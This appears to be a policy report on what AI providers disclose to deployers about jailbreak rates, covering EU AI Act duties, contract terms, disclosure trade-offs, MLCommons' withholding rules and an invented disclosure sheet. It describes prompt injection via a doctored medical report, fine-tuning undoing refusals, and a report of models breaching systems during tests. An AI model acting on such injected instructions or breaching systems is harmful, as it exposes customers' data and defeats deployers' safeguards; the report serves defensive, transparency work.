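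Providers share some of this information with each other. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, its members have shared security vulnerabilities and collections of jailbreaks through a confidential arrangement. This should help a provider block an attack discovered on a competitor's model. A deployer such as an insurer isn't a member, so it doesn't receive this information.

Proposals for a central body have mostly concerned governments and providers. In June, CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, urged the US government to collect reports of new jailbreaks in one place, assess their severity and respond accordingly. It also proposed that CAISI and the National Security Agency meet monthly with model providers to review current attacks and defences. Such a process might have spared Fable 5's customers some of the 18 days.

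Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and set up an independent clearinghouse. It would take reports year-round, grade them on a common scale and tell every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time. After an embargo, researchers could publish with credit and receive a developer-funded bounty. The clearinghouse would also publish statistics for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how severe they were and how long the developer took to fix them.

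Those statistics are the part that deployers could use. The time taken to fix a jailbreak would be especially valuable, because no provider's test results reveal it and it is a good guide to what to expect after the next discovery. Deployers would need to interpret the number of jailbreaks more carefully. A popular model attracts more researchers, and a provider that pays well attracts more reports, so a high count could reflect thorough searching. The count also isn't a success rate, for the same reasons that rates are hard to compare.

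Barton-Cooper and Gleave also think that providers should tell users about jailbreaks when it is safe to do so. But in their clearinghouse, the early warning goes to developers and governments, while businesses that build on the models would have to wait for the embargo to end. That wait may be unavoidable for the details of a technique, since thousands of companies couldn't keep them secret. Businesses could be told sooner that a model has an unrepaired weakness, along with its severity and subject, and the insurer could use that warning to restrict the chatbot's tools in the meantime.

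A small version of the reporting half already exists in FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton and other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's coordination process, which, unlike the providers' own bounty programmes, normally ends in a notice that any deployer can read. How much a deployer learns from the notice will depend on whether the providers take part. In CERT/CC's 2025 notice, six of the seven company entries contained no statement.

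## What law and contracts require providers to tell deployers

Companies could leave their entries in CERT/CC's notice blank because nothing obliged them to reply. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, obliges providers to give certain information to businesses that build on their models, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers that don't. The required information doesn't include a jailbreak rate. Providers give the details of attack tests to the regulator, but deployers have a broader right to understand a model's limitations. The insurer could use that right to ask for a figure, although the provider would have arguments for refusing.

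### What the AI Act entitles a deployer to know

The Act calls models like Claude and GPT "general-purpose AI models". The main rule on documenting them, in the European Commission's *Article 53*, requires a provider to keep one file for regulators and another for businesses that intend to build on the model.

The regulators' file describes how the provider trained and tested the model and includes the evaluation results. The provider gives it to a national authority or the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on request. The deployers' file must give businesses "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties under the Act.

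The European Commission's *Annex XII* sets out the minimum contents of the deployers' file, including the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, release date, number of parameters, licence, and input and output formats. The list doesn't include robustness or any test results. The closest item is information about the data used for training, testing and validation, so the insurer might learn where a provider's test data came from but not how the model performed.

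The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* reproduces the fuller list of what the regulators' file must contain. The list includes extra items for models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, whose failures could harm public health, safety or society as a whole. Providers of these models must describe their evaluation results, the criteria and metrics they used, and any adversarial testing, meaning deliberate attacks on the model by the provider's staff or outsiders.

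Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its transparency chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani), includes a form that marks who should receive each item. On the form, providers report the energy used to train the model, in megawatt-hours and to at least two significant figures, and how they measured it. The form has no row for the result of any safety test. However, if a provider makes its evaluation code available, it should use the form to tell deployers how to get it, and an insurer could then rerun the test.

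Under the Code's chapter for systemic-risk models, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), providers that sign it give the AI Office detailed descriptions of their evaluation results and safeguards. They publish a summary only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information.

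| Information | Deployers | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy and intended uses | Yes | On request |
| Input and output formats | Yes | On request |
| Type and origin of training and test data | Yes | On request |
| Energy used for training | No | On request |
| Results of systemic-risk evaluations | Public summary, where there is one | Detailed description on request |
| Safeguards | Public summary, where there is one | Detailed description on request |
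| Serious incidents | No | First report within 2 to 15 days |

The AI Office can expect much better evidence than the insurer gets. The safety chapter calls for evaluations with "high scientific and technical rigour" and suggests ways to demonstrate it, including large enough samples, tests of statistical power, figures for how often human labellers agree, and repeat runs with safeguards of different strengths. Providers can also document how the test conditions differ from real use. These details would answer most of the insurer's questions about a figure like Fable 5's 0.41%. A provider that follows the chapter closely should already have recorded many of them, so sending them to the insurer would take little extra work. But the evaluations concern systemic risks, so they are unlikely to include a figure for insurance fraud.

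An insurer that downloads an open-source model may be entitled to even less, because Article 53 exempts providers of such models from keeping either file unless the model poses systemic risk.

### Whether a jailbreak rate is a "limitation"

The insurer's best argument is that Annex XII sets only a minimum. A provider could supply every item on it and still leave a deployer with a poor understanding of the model's limitations. According to the recital behind the rule, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 11 Technical Documentation Referred to in Article 53(1), Point (a)*, businesses need a good understanding of a model to build it into their products and to meet their legal duties. How often a model's refusals fail is a limitation in any ordinary sense, and it affects which filters and tools the insurer chooses.

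The provider can reply that lawmakers required evaluation results in the documentation for regulators but not in the documentation for deployers, presumably on purpose. It can also point to its published system card, or argue that a detailed breakdown of successful attacks is a trade secret, which Article 53 protects.

On balance, the insurer has a good case for demanding some measured information, and a weaker case for demanding any particular figure. A warning that "the model may sometimes produce unsafe output" hardly gives anyone a good understanding of the model. But the Act doesn't specify a test, so a provider could offer an existing prompt injection rate for coding when the insurer wants a jailbreak rate for customer service.

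Under Oliver and Bommasani's chapter of the Code, signatories publish contact details that deployers such as the insurer can use to request information. If a deployer needs additional information to understand the model's limitations "relevant for its integration" into the product, or to comply with the Act, signatories must supply it within 14 days, except in exceptional circumstances.

Because the information has to be necessary, a provider could easily turn down a request that just says "please send us your jailbreak rate". The insurer would do better to explain which decision depends on the answer:

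"We are building a claims chatbot. Before we connect it to medical records, we need to know how often customers can get your model to reveal information that its system prompt tells it to withhold. Please include how many tries the attacker had and which of your safeguards were running."

The insurer should first check that the provider has signed the transparency chapter. A provider that hasn't signed must still comply with Article 53, but it can choose how and isn't bound by the 14-day limit. The reply may also be confidential, because recipients of this documentation have to protect trade secrets. In that case, the insurer could use the rate to choose a model but might not be free to publish the rate or show it to a rival provider.

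### What the insurer can do if the provider refuses

A deployer can complain to the AI Office under a procedure described in the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026). The deployer must explain why it counts as a downstream provider, give reasons for its complaint and, if possible, attach evidence. If the provider refused a request that clearly explained why the deployer needed the model's remaining jailbreak rate, the request and refusal would be useful evidence. The Commission handles complaints confidentially but doesn't accept anonymous ones, so some businesses will hesitate to complain about a company whose model runs their product.

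The AI Office has the power to act on a complaint. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative and thinks the requests show that the AI Office now expects companies to be ready.

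The Commission could require providers to give deployers jailbreak rates by adding a line to Annex XII, which would be faster than establishing the duty through individual complaints. Article 53 lets it amend the annex through a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects, normally within three months. The amendment would have to respond to "evolving technological developments", and the spread of chatbots with access to customers' records would plausibly count.

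A new line in the annex requiring a jailbreak rate would work only if it also specified how to measure the rate. Otherwise, providers could choose the easiest test and give every deployer a reassuring number. Article 53 of the Act already empowers the Commission to set measurement methods so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable", particularly for computing power and energy use.

### Changes and incidents

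The insurer also needs to know when a rate is out of date. Under the Code, a provider updates its documentation when the information in it changes, and keeps old versions for ten years after the model's release. The form includes a date and a version number, which let the insurer match a document to the model it tested.

This duty covers only the information in the form, which doesn't include safeguards. When Anthropic gave Fable 5 a stricter classifier after its suspension, the model's architecture, licence and input formats could all have stayed the same, so the form might not have needed any changes.

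Providers that sign the Code's safety chapter have firm deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities. Each deadline is counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved.

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
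| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. It has to analyse the root cause, including the inputs involved and how anyone got round the safeguards.

Suppose several insurers run chatbots on the same model, and someone uses a new jailbreak to extract medical records from one of the chatbots. If the leak counts as a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, the provider should report it to the AI Office within 15 days and eventually give a detailed account of the attack. The chapter also requires signatories to help deployers report incidents to them, but it doesn't require the provider to warn the other insurers using the model.

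### The extra duties for high-risk systems

The Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, those used where mistakes could seriously affect people's safety or rights. A chatbot that explains policies and tracks claims probably isn't one. But the Act lists assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance as high-risk uses. If the insurer turned its chatbot into a tool that quotes health premiums and licensed it to independent brokers, the insurer would be the provider of a high-risk system and the brokers would be its deployers.

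Under *Article 13* of the EU AI Act, the insurer would have to give the brokers instructions that state the level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity they can expect, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could change that level. *Article 15* requires the system to resist attempts to alter its outputs by exploiting weaknesses, and mentions "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake".

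Prompt injection fits this description well. If a doctored medical report makes the tool quote a lower premium, an outsider has altered the tool's output. Jailbreaks fit slightly less well, because Article 15 refers to "unauthorised third parties" and a broker who jailbreaks the tool is an authorised user. A regulator would probably give that distinction little weight, since nobody authorised the broker to attack the tool.

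The insurer therefore has to describe the robustness of a product whose most unpredictable part came from another company. It can test the finished tool if the provider allows this, but the file for deployers under Article 53 needn't include what only the provider knows, such as which attacks have worked on other customers.

Even the brokers might not get a jailbreak rate. Article 15 requires makers to declare "the relevant accuracy metrics" but has no equivalent requirement for robustness or cybersecurity metrics. It leaves the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Until a method is agreed, a maker could state that its product "withstood testing against common attacks", which is of little use to a broker comparing two tools.

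A high-risk system can meet the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers digital products in general. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the EU's July 2026 amendments to the AI Act, restates this rule. A declaration of compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act may cover passwords and software updates in detail without including how often a model obeys a hidden instruction.

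### The duty to cooperate

The European Commission's *Article 25* is meant to give the maker of a high-risk system the provider's knowledge it needs to meet its duties under the Act. The maker and the suppliers of the system's components must sign a written agreement specifying the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. The July 2026 amendments added "AI model" to the list of things a supplier might provide, so the rule clearly covers the company that trained the insurer's base model. They also made a breach punishable by a fine. MLex's *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* had reported a provisional deal on both changes.

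Another part of Article 25 comes closer to what the insurer wants. It applies when a business changes the purpose of somebody else's finished AI system in a way that makes it high-risk, for example by turning a general-purpose assistant into a tool for pricing health insurance. The original supplier must then provide access for testing and validation and, where relevant to compliance, tell the business about "known limitations and failure modes", which surely include known jailbreaks.

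The supplier can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use might be enough, so a cautious legal department may want to include it in all of the company's terms. The exemption doesn't apply to the rule on written agreements, so an insurer that builds its own high-risk system on a provider's model should still get a written agreement.

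The Act is much less clear about what the agreement must contain. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, notes that it requires only what is necessary under the "generally acknowledged state of the art" and for the maker's compliance. This leaves room for different products, but the uncertainty could also discourage investment. Schnurr worries that suppliers may stop supplying makers of high-risk systems if they find the duty vague or excessive. Microsoft and other companies supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, and some of them would have to share the information, but the concern is plausible. A provider with thousands of customers might well prefer to ban the use of its model for health-insurance pricing rather than negotiate over test results with every customer who wants to use it that way.

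Other companies may also stand between a deployer and the company that trained the model. An insurer that rents a model through a cloud platform has a contract with the platform, but possibly none with the model's developer. If the insurer instead buys an assistant built on another company's model, the assistant's maker may not have full information about the model either. Schnurr adds that an AI agent may connect to outside web services while running, without the operators of those services knowing that they have become part of a high-risk system. Signing a written agreement with every website an agent visits is impractical.

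Fine-tuning creates another gap. *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), from the law firm Orrick, explains that a business that modifies a model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is large enough. Below that threshold, neither the Act nor the Commission's guidelines establish who must ensure that the modified model complies, so possibly nobody has to update the documentation. Fine-tuning on the insurer's few thousand past conversations would almost certainly fall below the threshold. Yet in some experiments, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples was enough to undo most of a model's refusals, so even a change this small can mean the provider's jailbreak rate is no longer reliable.

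The July 2026 amendments postponed Articles 13, 15 and 25 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as health-insurance pricing, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products like medical devices that already have their own safety rules. Most systems launched before the relevant date will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An insurer that launches its pricing tool in November 2027 and doesn't change the design could avoid the rules for years. Replacing the base model might count as a significant change, which would give some businesses a reason to keep an old model that is less resistant to jailbreaks.

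The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms for these agreements. They would help smaller deployers most, because an insurer with two lawyers could start from a text that others had already debated. The amendments didn't add "AI model" to the sentence about these terms, but that sentence lists components, and a model is a component of the insurer's tool.

### A ban that depends on how well safeguards work

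One part of the Act already makes a jailbreak rate legally important. Since 2 December 2026, it has banned certain AI systems that can produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers systems built for that purpose, as well as systems that lack adequate safeguards against such output and for which it is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification.

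*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, which collects the lawmakers' reasoning, explains what "adequate" means. Safeguards must match the state of the art, allow for foreseeable attempts to get round them, and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the output. A company would struggle to demonstrate this without attacking its own system and recording how often the attacks succeed. If someone reports a working jailbreak, the company must take reasonable corrective measures.

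This could affect the insurer if its chatbot edits images, for example to mark the damage in a customer's photo of a car. The ban applies to whoever puts the system into service, so the insurer would want evidence that the provider's safeguards work. Neither the ban nor the recital specifies a maximum success rate, and the amendments don't require the provider to share its results. Unless the provider shares them anyway, the insurer's safest choice is to leave out image editing, which a claims chatbot hardly needs.

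### State laws in the United States

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 require disclosure to the public or the state, but none gives a deployer its own right to test results. California's law is the easiest for a deployer to use. When large developers release a new frontier model, they must publish a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. The law also bars them from making materially false or misleading statements about those risks.

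The insurer can therefore put some trust in what a provider publishes about biological weapons or major cyberattacks. But SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. That threshold is far too high for the insurer's purposes, since it excludes cases such as a customer persuading a chatbot to reveal a neighbour's claim. Reports of critical safety incidents go to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so a deployer that wants a warning has to arrange one in its contract.

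### What to look for in a contract

The insurer should first check who its contract is with. If it rents the model through a cloud platform, the provider's promises to its direct customers may not apply. The right to documentation under Article 53 doesn't depend on a contract, so the insurer can still send its request to the provider.

The contract also affects how much of the loss a deployer bears after a successful attack. Contracts for online services commonly disclaim any warranty that the service is free of faults and limit the supplier's liability to a sum based on the customer's fees. Suppose the insurer pays $200,000 a year for its model, the contract caps liability at one year's fees, and a jailbreak exposes records at a cost of $2 million. Even if the provider accepted full responsibility, the insurer would bear 90% of the loss. A promise to defend customers against legal claims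 may not help either, because it may cover only copyright claims and not claims over a medical file that the insurer's chatbot disclosed.

These clauses make the jailbreak rate more valuable to the insurer, because a business that can't pass its losses on to a supplier needs to know how likely they are.

A deployer with some bargaining power could ask for four things.

| Request | Possible wording |
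|---|---|
| A described test | The provider will supply attack success rates for the version and safeguards that the customer uses, with the test conditions set out in a schedule. |
| Updated results | The provider will repeat the test after replacing the model or materially changing its safeguards, and send the results within 30 days. |
| Notice | The provider will give 14 days' notice of planned changes to safeguards. It will report emergency changes, and confirmed jailbreaks relevant to the customer's product, within two working days. |
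| Permission to test | The customer and its contractors may attack the customer's own product from a registered account, and may share the results with regulators and the customer's own clients. |

The insurer should put the test conditions in the contract. If the contract promises only "the provider's standard robustness results", the provider can replace a hard test with an easy one without breaching the contract.

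Two working days should be enough time to notify customers. Providers that sign the Code's safety chapter have already agreed to report serious cybersecurity breaches to the AI Office within five, and a customer notice can be much shorter than such a report because it needn't include a root cause or explain how the attack works. Fourteen days' notice of planned changes would give the insurer time to check whether a new classifier blocks honest customers. The exception for emergencies is necessary because providers shouldn't have to leave a dangerous jailbreak open for two weeks while their customers run tests.

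Permission to test is probably the easiest request for a provider to grant. A registered account lets the provider distinguish the insurer's testers from real attackers, and the contract can exclude subjects unrelated to insurance, such as biological weapons. An insurer that makes a high-risk tool also needs the right to share test results. It has to tell its brokers how robust the tool is, and it can't do that if its contract with the provider makes every result confidential.

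A small deployer may have to accept the provider's standard terms. It could still ask the provider for a written answer before signing, or make a joint request with other businesses in its trade. For example, a provider might reply to an association of insurers even if it would ignore a single broker.

### Why a provider would refuse to guarantee a maximum rate

A provider has good reasons to refuse if the insurer asks for something simpler, such as a promise that no more than 1% of attacks will succeed. The provider doesn't control what attackers invent or how the insurer builds its product. In one experiment mentioned earlier, changing only the system prompt raised an attack's success rate from 2% to 58%, so a provider that had guaranteed at most 5% would have broken its promise without changing anything itself.

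The two sides would also struggle to agree on whether the provider had kept the guarantee. Suppose the insurer makes 300 independent attempts and six succeed, a rate of 2%, which is twice the guaranteed maximum of 1%. If the true rate were exactly 1%, six or more attempts would still succeed about 8% of the time. If the true rate were 2%, three or fewer would succeed about 15% of the time, and the insurer would wrongly conclude that the provider had kept the guarantee. Before testing, the parties would also have to agree on what counts as an attack and who judges the responses.

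A guarantee could also push the provider into over-refusal, unless the contract limited that as well.

The provider's biggest worry is probably that all its customers could claim at once. A manufacturer whose machines break down at random can estimate the cost of a warranty from the average breakdown rate, but a new jailbreak can affect every business using the model on the same day. Flood insurance is harder to sell than bicycle theft insurance for the same reason.

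A narrower promise avoids most of these problems. The provider could guarantee that it ran the described test on the stated version and reported all the results accurately. The contract could also limit the jailbreak rate on that test, using the same requests, attacks and judge each time, and let the insurer leave without penalty if a later version exceeds the limit. The provider would then be answerable for what it can control, and would lose at most the fees of customers who left.

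## Which figures to disclose, to whom, and the objections

An insurer with a good lawyer might get a provider to put test results in its contract, but most deployers can't negotiate that and depend on what the provider gives all its customers. There is a good case for giving deployers measured jailbreak rates, but some figures would help attackers and others would mislead deployers.

### Why deployers need the figures

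The insurer needs a jailbreak rate to choose its model, filters and tools. It may later have to defend those choices to a regulator or to a customer whose records leaked. Without a figure, its only defense would be that it had picked a well-known provider. MLCommons says its benchmark results can help justify a choice of filters and provide evidence for a company's risk records.

Few deployers could measure the rate themselves. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), even specialist researchers often share a single connection to a new model and hit its usage limits before they can test thoroughly. Money is less of an obstacle for simple tests, since FAR.AI spent only about $3,700 attacking Grok 4.5. But the insurer would also need the provider's permission, and staff who can design attacks and label responses. Separate testing would also be wasteful, since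 1,000 customers who each spent $3,700 repeating the provider's test would spend $3.7 million measuring the same rate.

If deployers can't see how secure a model is, they also won't pay for security. George Akerlof described this problem in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), using the example of used cars. If only the seller knows whether a car is sound, buyers offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so the average car on the market gets worse and offers fall further.

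Suppose the insurer faces 1,000 attacks a year and loses $500 to each one that succeeds. It would lose $5,000 a year with a model that has a 1% jailbreak rate and $25,000 with one that has a 5% rate, so it should be willing to pay up to $20,000 a year more for the first model. If it can't tell the two models apart, it will pay no extra for either, and the provider that invested in better safeguards will earn nothing from that investment.

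Unlike car sellers, providers have reputations to protect, and governments press them to prevent catastrophic misuse regardless of what customers will pay. They have much less market incentive to prevent fraud and snooping. Some evidence suggests that business customers can change this. Wan and colleagues found that companies focused on selling to businesses scored considerably higher on their transparency index, and these included the top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs. But the index covered only 13 companies, and most of what it measures is unrelated to jailbreaks.

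### Showing attackers where to go

The most serious objection is that a public rate shows attackers which models are weak. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI itself points out that an attacker refused by one model will probably try several others. A ranking that names the models would save that attacker some time.

It might not save much work, because trying a few models takes little effort. FAR.AI built some of its successful attacks from parts that anyone could find online in about fifteen minutes. Some open-source developers have similar doubts about keeping software flaws secret. Coopersmith (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, quotes Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to treat any flaw found with a language model as "trivially discoverable by others" and stop handling such flaws in secret.

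Studies of software flaws have measured both the benefits and the harms of disclosure. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that disclosing a flaw raised the chance of a patch at any given moment nearly two and a half times. *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?* (Arora, Nandkumar and Telang, 2006) found that patching a secret flaw caused attacks to spike and then gradually decline, presumably because the patch showed attackers where the flaw was. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks.

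Attackers learn much less from a jailbreak rate than from a patch. Someone who reads that 4% of attacks succeed still doesn't know which ones, so a similar spike seems unlikely. The benefit may also be smaller, because providers often have no complete patch to hurry out. Anthropic could tighten Fable 5's classifier within weeks, but nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded. A published weakness in such a model remains useful to attackers as long as anyone runs the model.

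The danger also depends on whether the attacker can choose the model. Someone seeking help with a weapon can use any model and will prefer the one that is easiest to jailbreak. Someone trying to defraud this insurer has to attack the model it uses. A fraudster could choose between insurers based on their models, but would first have to find out which model each one used. The objection therefore justifies withholding attack techniques, and perhaps named models' results on weapons, but it is a weak reason to withhold how often a model helps with insurance fraud.

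### Training to the test

Providers may also train their models to pass a published test. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* describes this as a common criticism of benchmarks and cites Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people compete on it. A model could learn to refuse 200 published jailbreak prompts and remain just as vulnerable to others. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* adds that developers can tune a model to score well with a public judge, and cites research that found most public benchmarks have almost no longevity.

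A tester can avoid most of this by publishing the method and results but not the prompts, though outsiders then can't repeat the test. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so deployers can't assume there was no overlap.

One compromise is to split the prompts at random into a public half and a private half. Outsiders could rerun the public half, and deployers could rely on the private rate. The halves should be about equally difficult, so if a model fails on 1% of the public prompts and 7% of the private ones, in a sample large enough to rule out chance, the developer has probably trained on the public half.

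### False confidence

A deployer that sees a low rate may take risks that the test didn't cover. Cisco, which sells AI security products, attacked eight open-weight models and found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded two to ten times as often as single messages. If the same were true of the insurer's model, a single-message rate of 0.5% would mean a rate of 1% to 5% in longer conversations. Giving its chatbot access to medical records because of the 0.5% would then be a bad decision, even though the figure was accurate.

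This objection is strong against publishing a bare percentage but weaker against publishing any figure at all, because deployers who get no figures may rely instead on launch announcements, which are not much more cautious. Manheim argues in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that even bad evaluations provide some information, especially to people who understand how they work. Many deployers have no one who does, so a provider should put the upper limit first. "Up to 7.7% of these attacks may succeed" is harder to misread than "4%", and providers should never report a test with no successes as just "0%".

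### Figures that go stale

A rate can be out of date by the time a deployer reads it. CyberScoop reported 16 versions of Claude Code in the first half of June, and six updates to OpenAI's Codex. These are coding tools built around models, so many of the updates probably didn't change the model, but changes to the surrounding software can also affect how often attacks succeed. Tests also go out of date. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months".

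A provider couldn't repeat a full test 16 times in two weeks, but it could run a small fixed test after every update and repeat the full test when the result changes. With 200 requests, the small test would almost certainly detect a rise in the jailbreak rate from 4% to 12%, but it would probably miss a rise to 6%. Each figure should therefore also have an expiry date, because an old figure is more dangerous if it stays on a website for years without one.

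### Lawsuits and the cost of candour

Providers may fear that a weakness they publish will be used against them in court. Barton-Cooper and Gleave take this fear seriously and note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, though it later retreated from that position. But a provider that tests its model has already created a record that a court could probably order it to produce, and hiding the result from customers may look worse than the result itself.

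Disclosure also transfers some of the risk to the deployer. If the insurer launches its chatbot after reading that 4% of attacks expose other people's data, a customer's lawyer can ask why it went ahead. Some deployers might therefore prefer not to know the rate, but their customers are better off if the deployers know it.

A candid provider may also lose business to a rival that publishes nothing. Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) explains why providers might disclose anyway. The provider with the best figure has a reason to publish it, and the next best then publishes to avoid looking average. Eventually only the provider with the worst figure stays silent, and buyers infer that its figure is bad. This works only if buyers notice who is silent and can trust and compare the figures. Deployers can't do that yet, and the 2025 fall in transparency scores suggests that disclosure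 isn't spreading this way. A shared form would help by making omissions easy to spot. Large customers could also help by refusing to buy without a completed form.

### How MLCommons decides what to withhold

MLCommons faced several of these objections when it published its jailbreak results in October 2026. In a June statement, *The patch model is breaking*, it had called for a new way to disclose the findings of AI evaluations. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* cites that statement on the danger that results meant for developers can also show attackers which systems are vulnerable. The paper adds that a benchmark publicly compares systems, whereas ordinary software disclosure reports a single defect.

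MLCommons treated every decision to publish as irreversible and judged each item by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. For each hazard, it considered how severe, widespread and reversible the harm could be, and whether the content had a lawful use. It also considered how sophisticated the likely attackers were, and whether they lacked information or only materials.

| Material | Who can see it |
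|---|---|
| Each model's overall grade and resilience gap | Everyone |
| Results by hazard and by type of attack, averaged over all models | Everyone |
| Scoring rules and the judge's error rates | Everyone |
| Each model's results by hazard or type of attack | Withheld from publication for now |
| Attack prompts, code and the judge's detailed configuration | Authorised reviewers |

MLCommons will publish a model's results by hazard only when it can give margins of error, a condition that one of its member organisations suggested. It can't give them yet because its judge makes too many mistakes and it used only 24 requests per hazard. If a model fails on one plain request out of 24, its true failure rate could be from under 1% to about 20%.

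The rule has different consequences for the two most sensitive hazards. For weapons capable of mass harm, MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages over all models. For child sexual exploitation, child-safety experts advised that results for named models would help organisations that respond to such abuse. MLCommons therefore expects to publish those results in a later version, once it can give margins of error.

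The exception shows that who would use a result matters as much as how alarming the subject is. By the same reasoning, MLCommons should prioritize each model's privacy results, which many ordinary businesses could use but would help few attackers. Its demand for margins of error is sensible but not entirely consistent, because it published overall grades produced by the same error-prone judge. It justified publishing them on the grounds that comparing every model with a fixed reference cancels some of the error.

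### What to publish, share in confidence, or send at once

Providers could adapt this approach for their own customers. The table sorts the information by how useful it is to deployers and how much it would help attackers.

| Recipient | Information | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Rates for everyday hazards, test conditions, over-refusal, tester and expiry date | Buyers need these before they sign a contract |
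| Customers, in confidence | How long an expert needed, the subject and severity of unfixed weaknesses, and results for the customer's own configuration | These help customers limit the damage but could attract attackers |
| Affected customers, as soon as possible | New jailbreaks relevant to their products, important changes to safeguards, and withdrawn results | The information loses much of its value within days |
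| Authorised reviewers | Prompts, techniques and full test records | Reviewers can check the figures without giving attackers a manual |

Confidential information shared with thousands of customers will leak, so it should include only what would do limited harm in public. That rules out any description of how an attack works. Confidential results also do little to build public trust. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argues that the purpose of evaluating a model is to have someone other than the developer tell the public whether the developer's claims are sound. The main rates should be public for that reason too.

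Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* shows how an outside tester can time disclosure. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, generally tells the developer first about serious security weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and makes them public within 60 days. If other systems may be vulnerable, it may also tell their developers and the platforms that host them. For less clear-cut flaws in a model's behaviour, it considers, among other things, whether publicity would "help consumers pick safer products".

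Urgent notices need a deadline, or providers will each choose their own. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case that didn't involve jailbreaks. In late July, the testing company Irregular told Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that their models had breached systems during its tests. Irregular considered it a single issue, but the four companies disclosed it separately, with Google last. A deployer using models from two of them could have heard about the same problem weeks apart.

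A central body could also send the notices. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025) proposes a standard flaw report and a coordination centre that would pass each report to everyone it affects. Longpre and Appel worry that researchers who report flaws often tell only one developer, although other companies' models share the weakness. The centre should also notify deployers, at least with a warning that omits the technique.

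### A disclosure sheet

The form below fits on one or two pages. The model, Larch 2, and all the entries are invented. Brackets contain 95% confidence intervals. A "try" is a new conversation that uses a known jailbreak chosen at random, and a request counts as broken if any of its tries succeeds.

| Field | Entry for Larch 2 (invented) | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and dates | Larch 2, released 14 October 2026, tested 2 to 20 November 2026 | Everyone |
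| Configuration | Developer interface, safeguards version 7 switched on, 300-word customer-service system prompt, default temperature, no documents or tools | Everyone |
| Hazards | Insurance fraud (200 requests), disclosure of other people's data placed in the prompt (200 requests) | Everyone |
| Baseline unsafe rate | Fraud 1.0% (0.3 to 3.6%), data 3.0% (1.4 to 6.4%) | Everyone |
| Success within 1 try | Fraud 1.5% (0.5 to 4.3%), data 4.0% (2.0 to 7.7%) | Everyone |
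| Success within 10 tries | Fraud 5.0% (2.7 to 9.0%), data 6.0% (3.5 to 10.2%) | Everyone |
| Success within 100 tries | Fraud 12.0% (8.2 to 17.2%), data 7.0% (4.2 to 11.4%) | Everyone |
| Adaptive experts | Two testers with 40 hours each. One found a universal jailbreak for fraud after 31 hours. Neither found one for data. | Customers |
| Judge error | People confirmed a success for every request counted. The judge missed 12 of 120 known successes. | Everyone |
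| Over-refusal | 18 of 1,000 harmless insurance questions blocked, or 1.8% (1.1 to 2.8%) | Everyone |
| Worst open finding | High severity, fraud only, fix due in January 2027 | Customers |
| Tester and payer | Outside laboratory, for a fixed fee that the provider paid in advance | Everyone |
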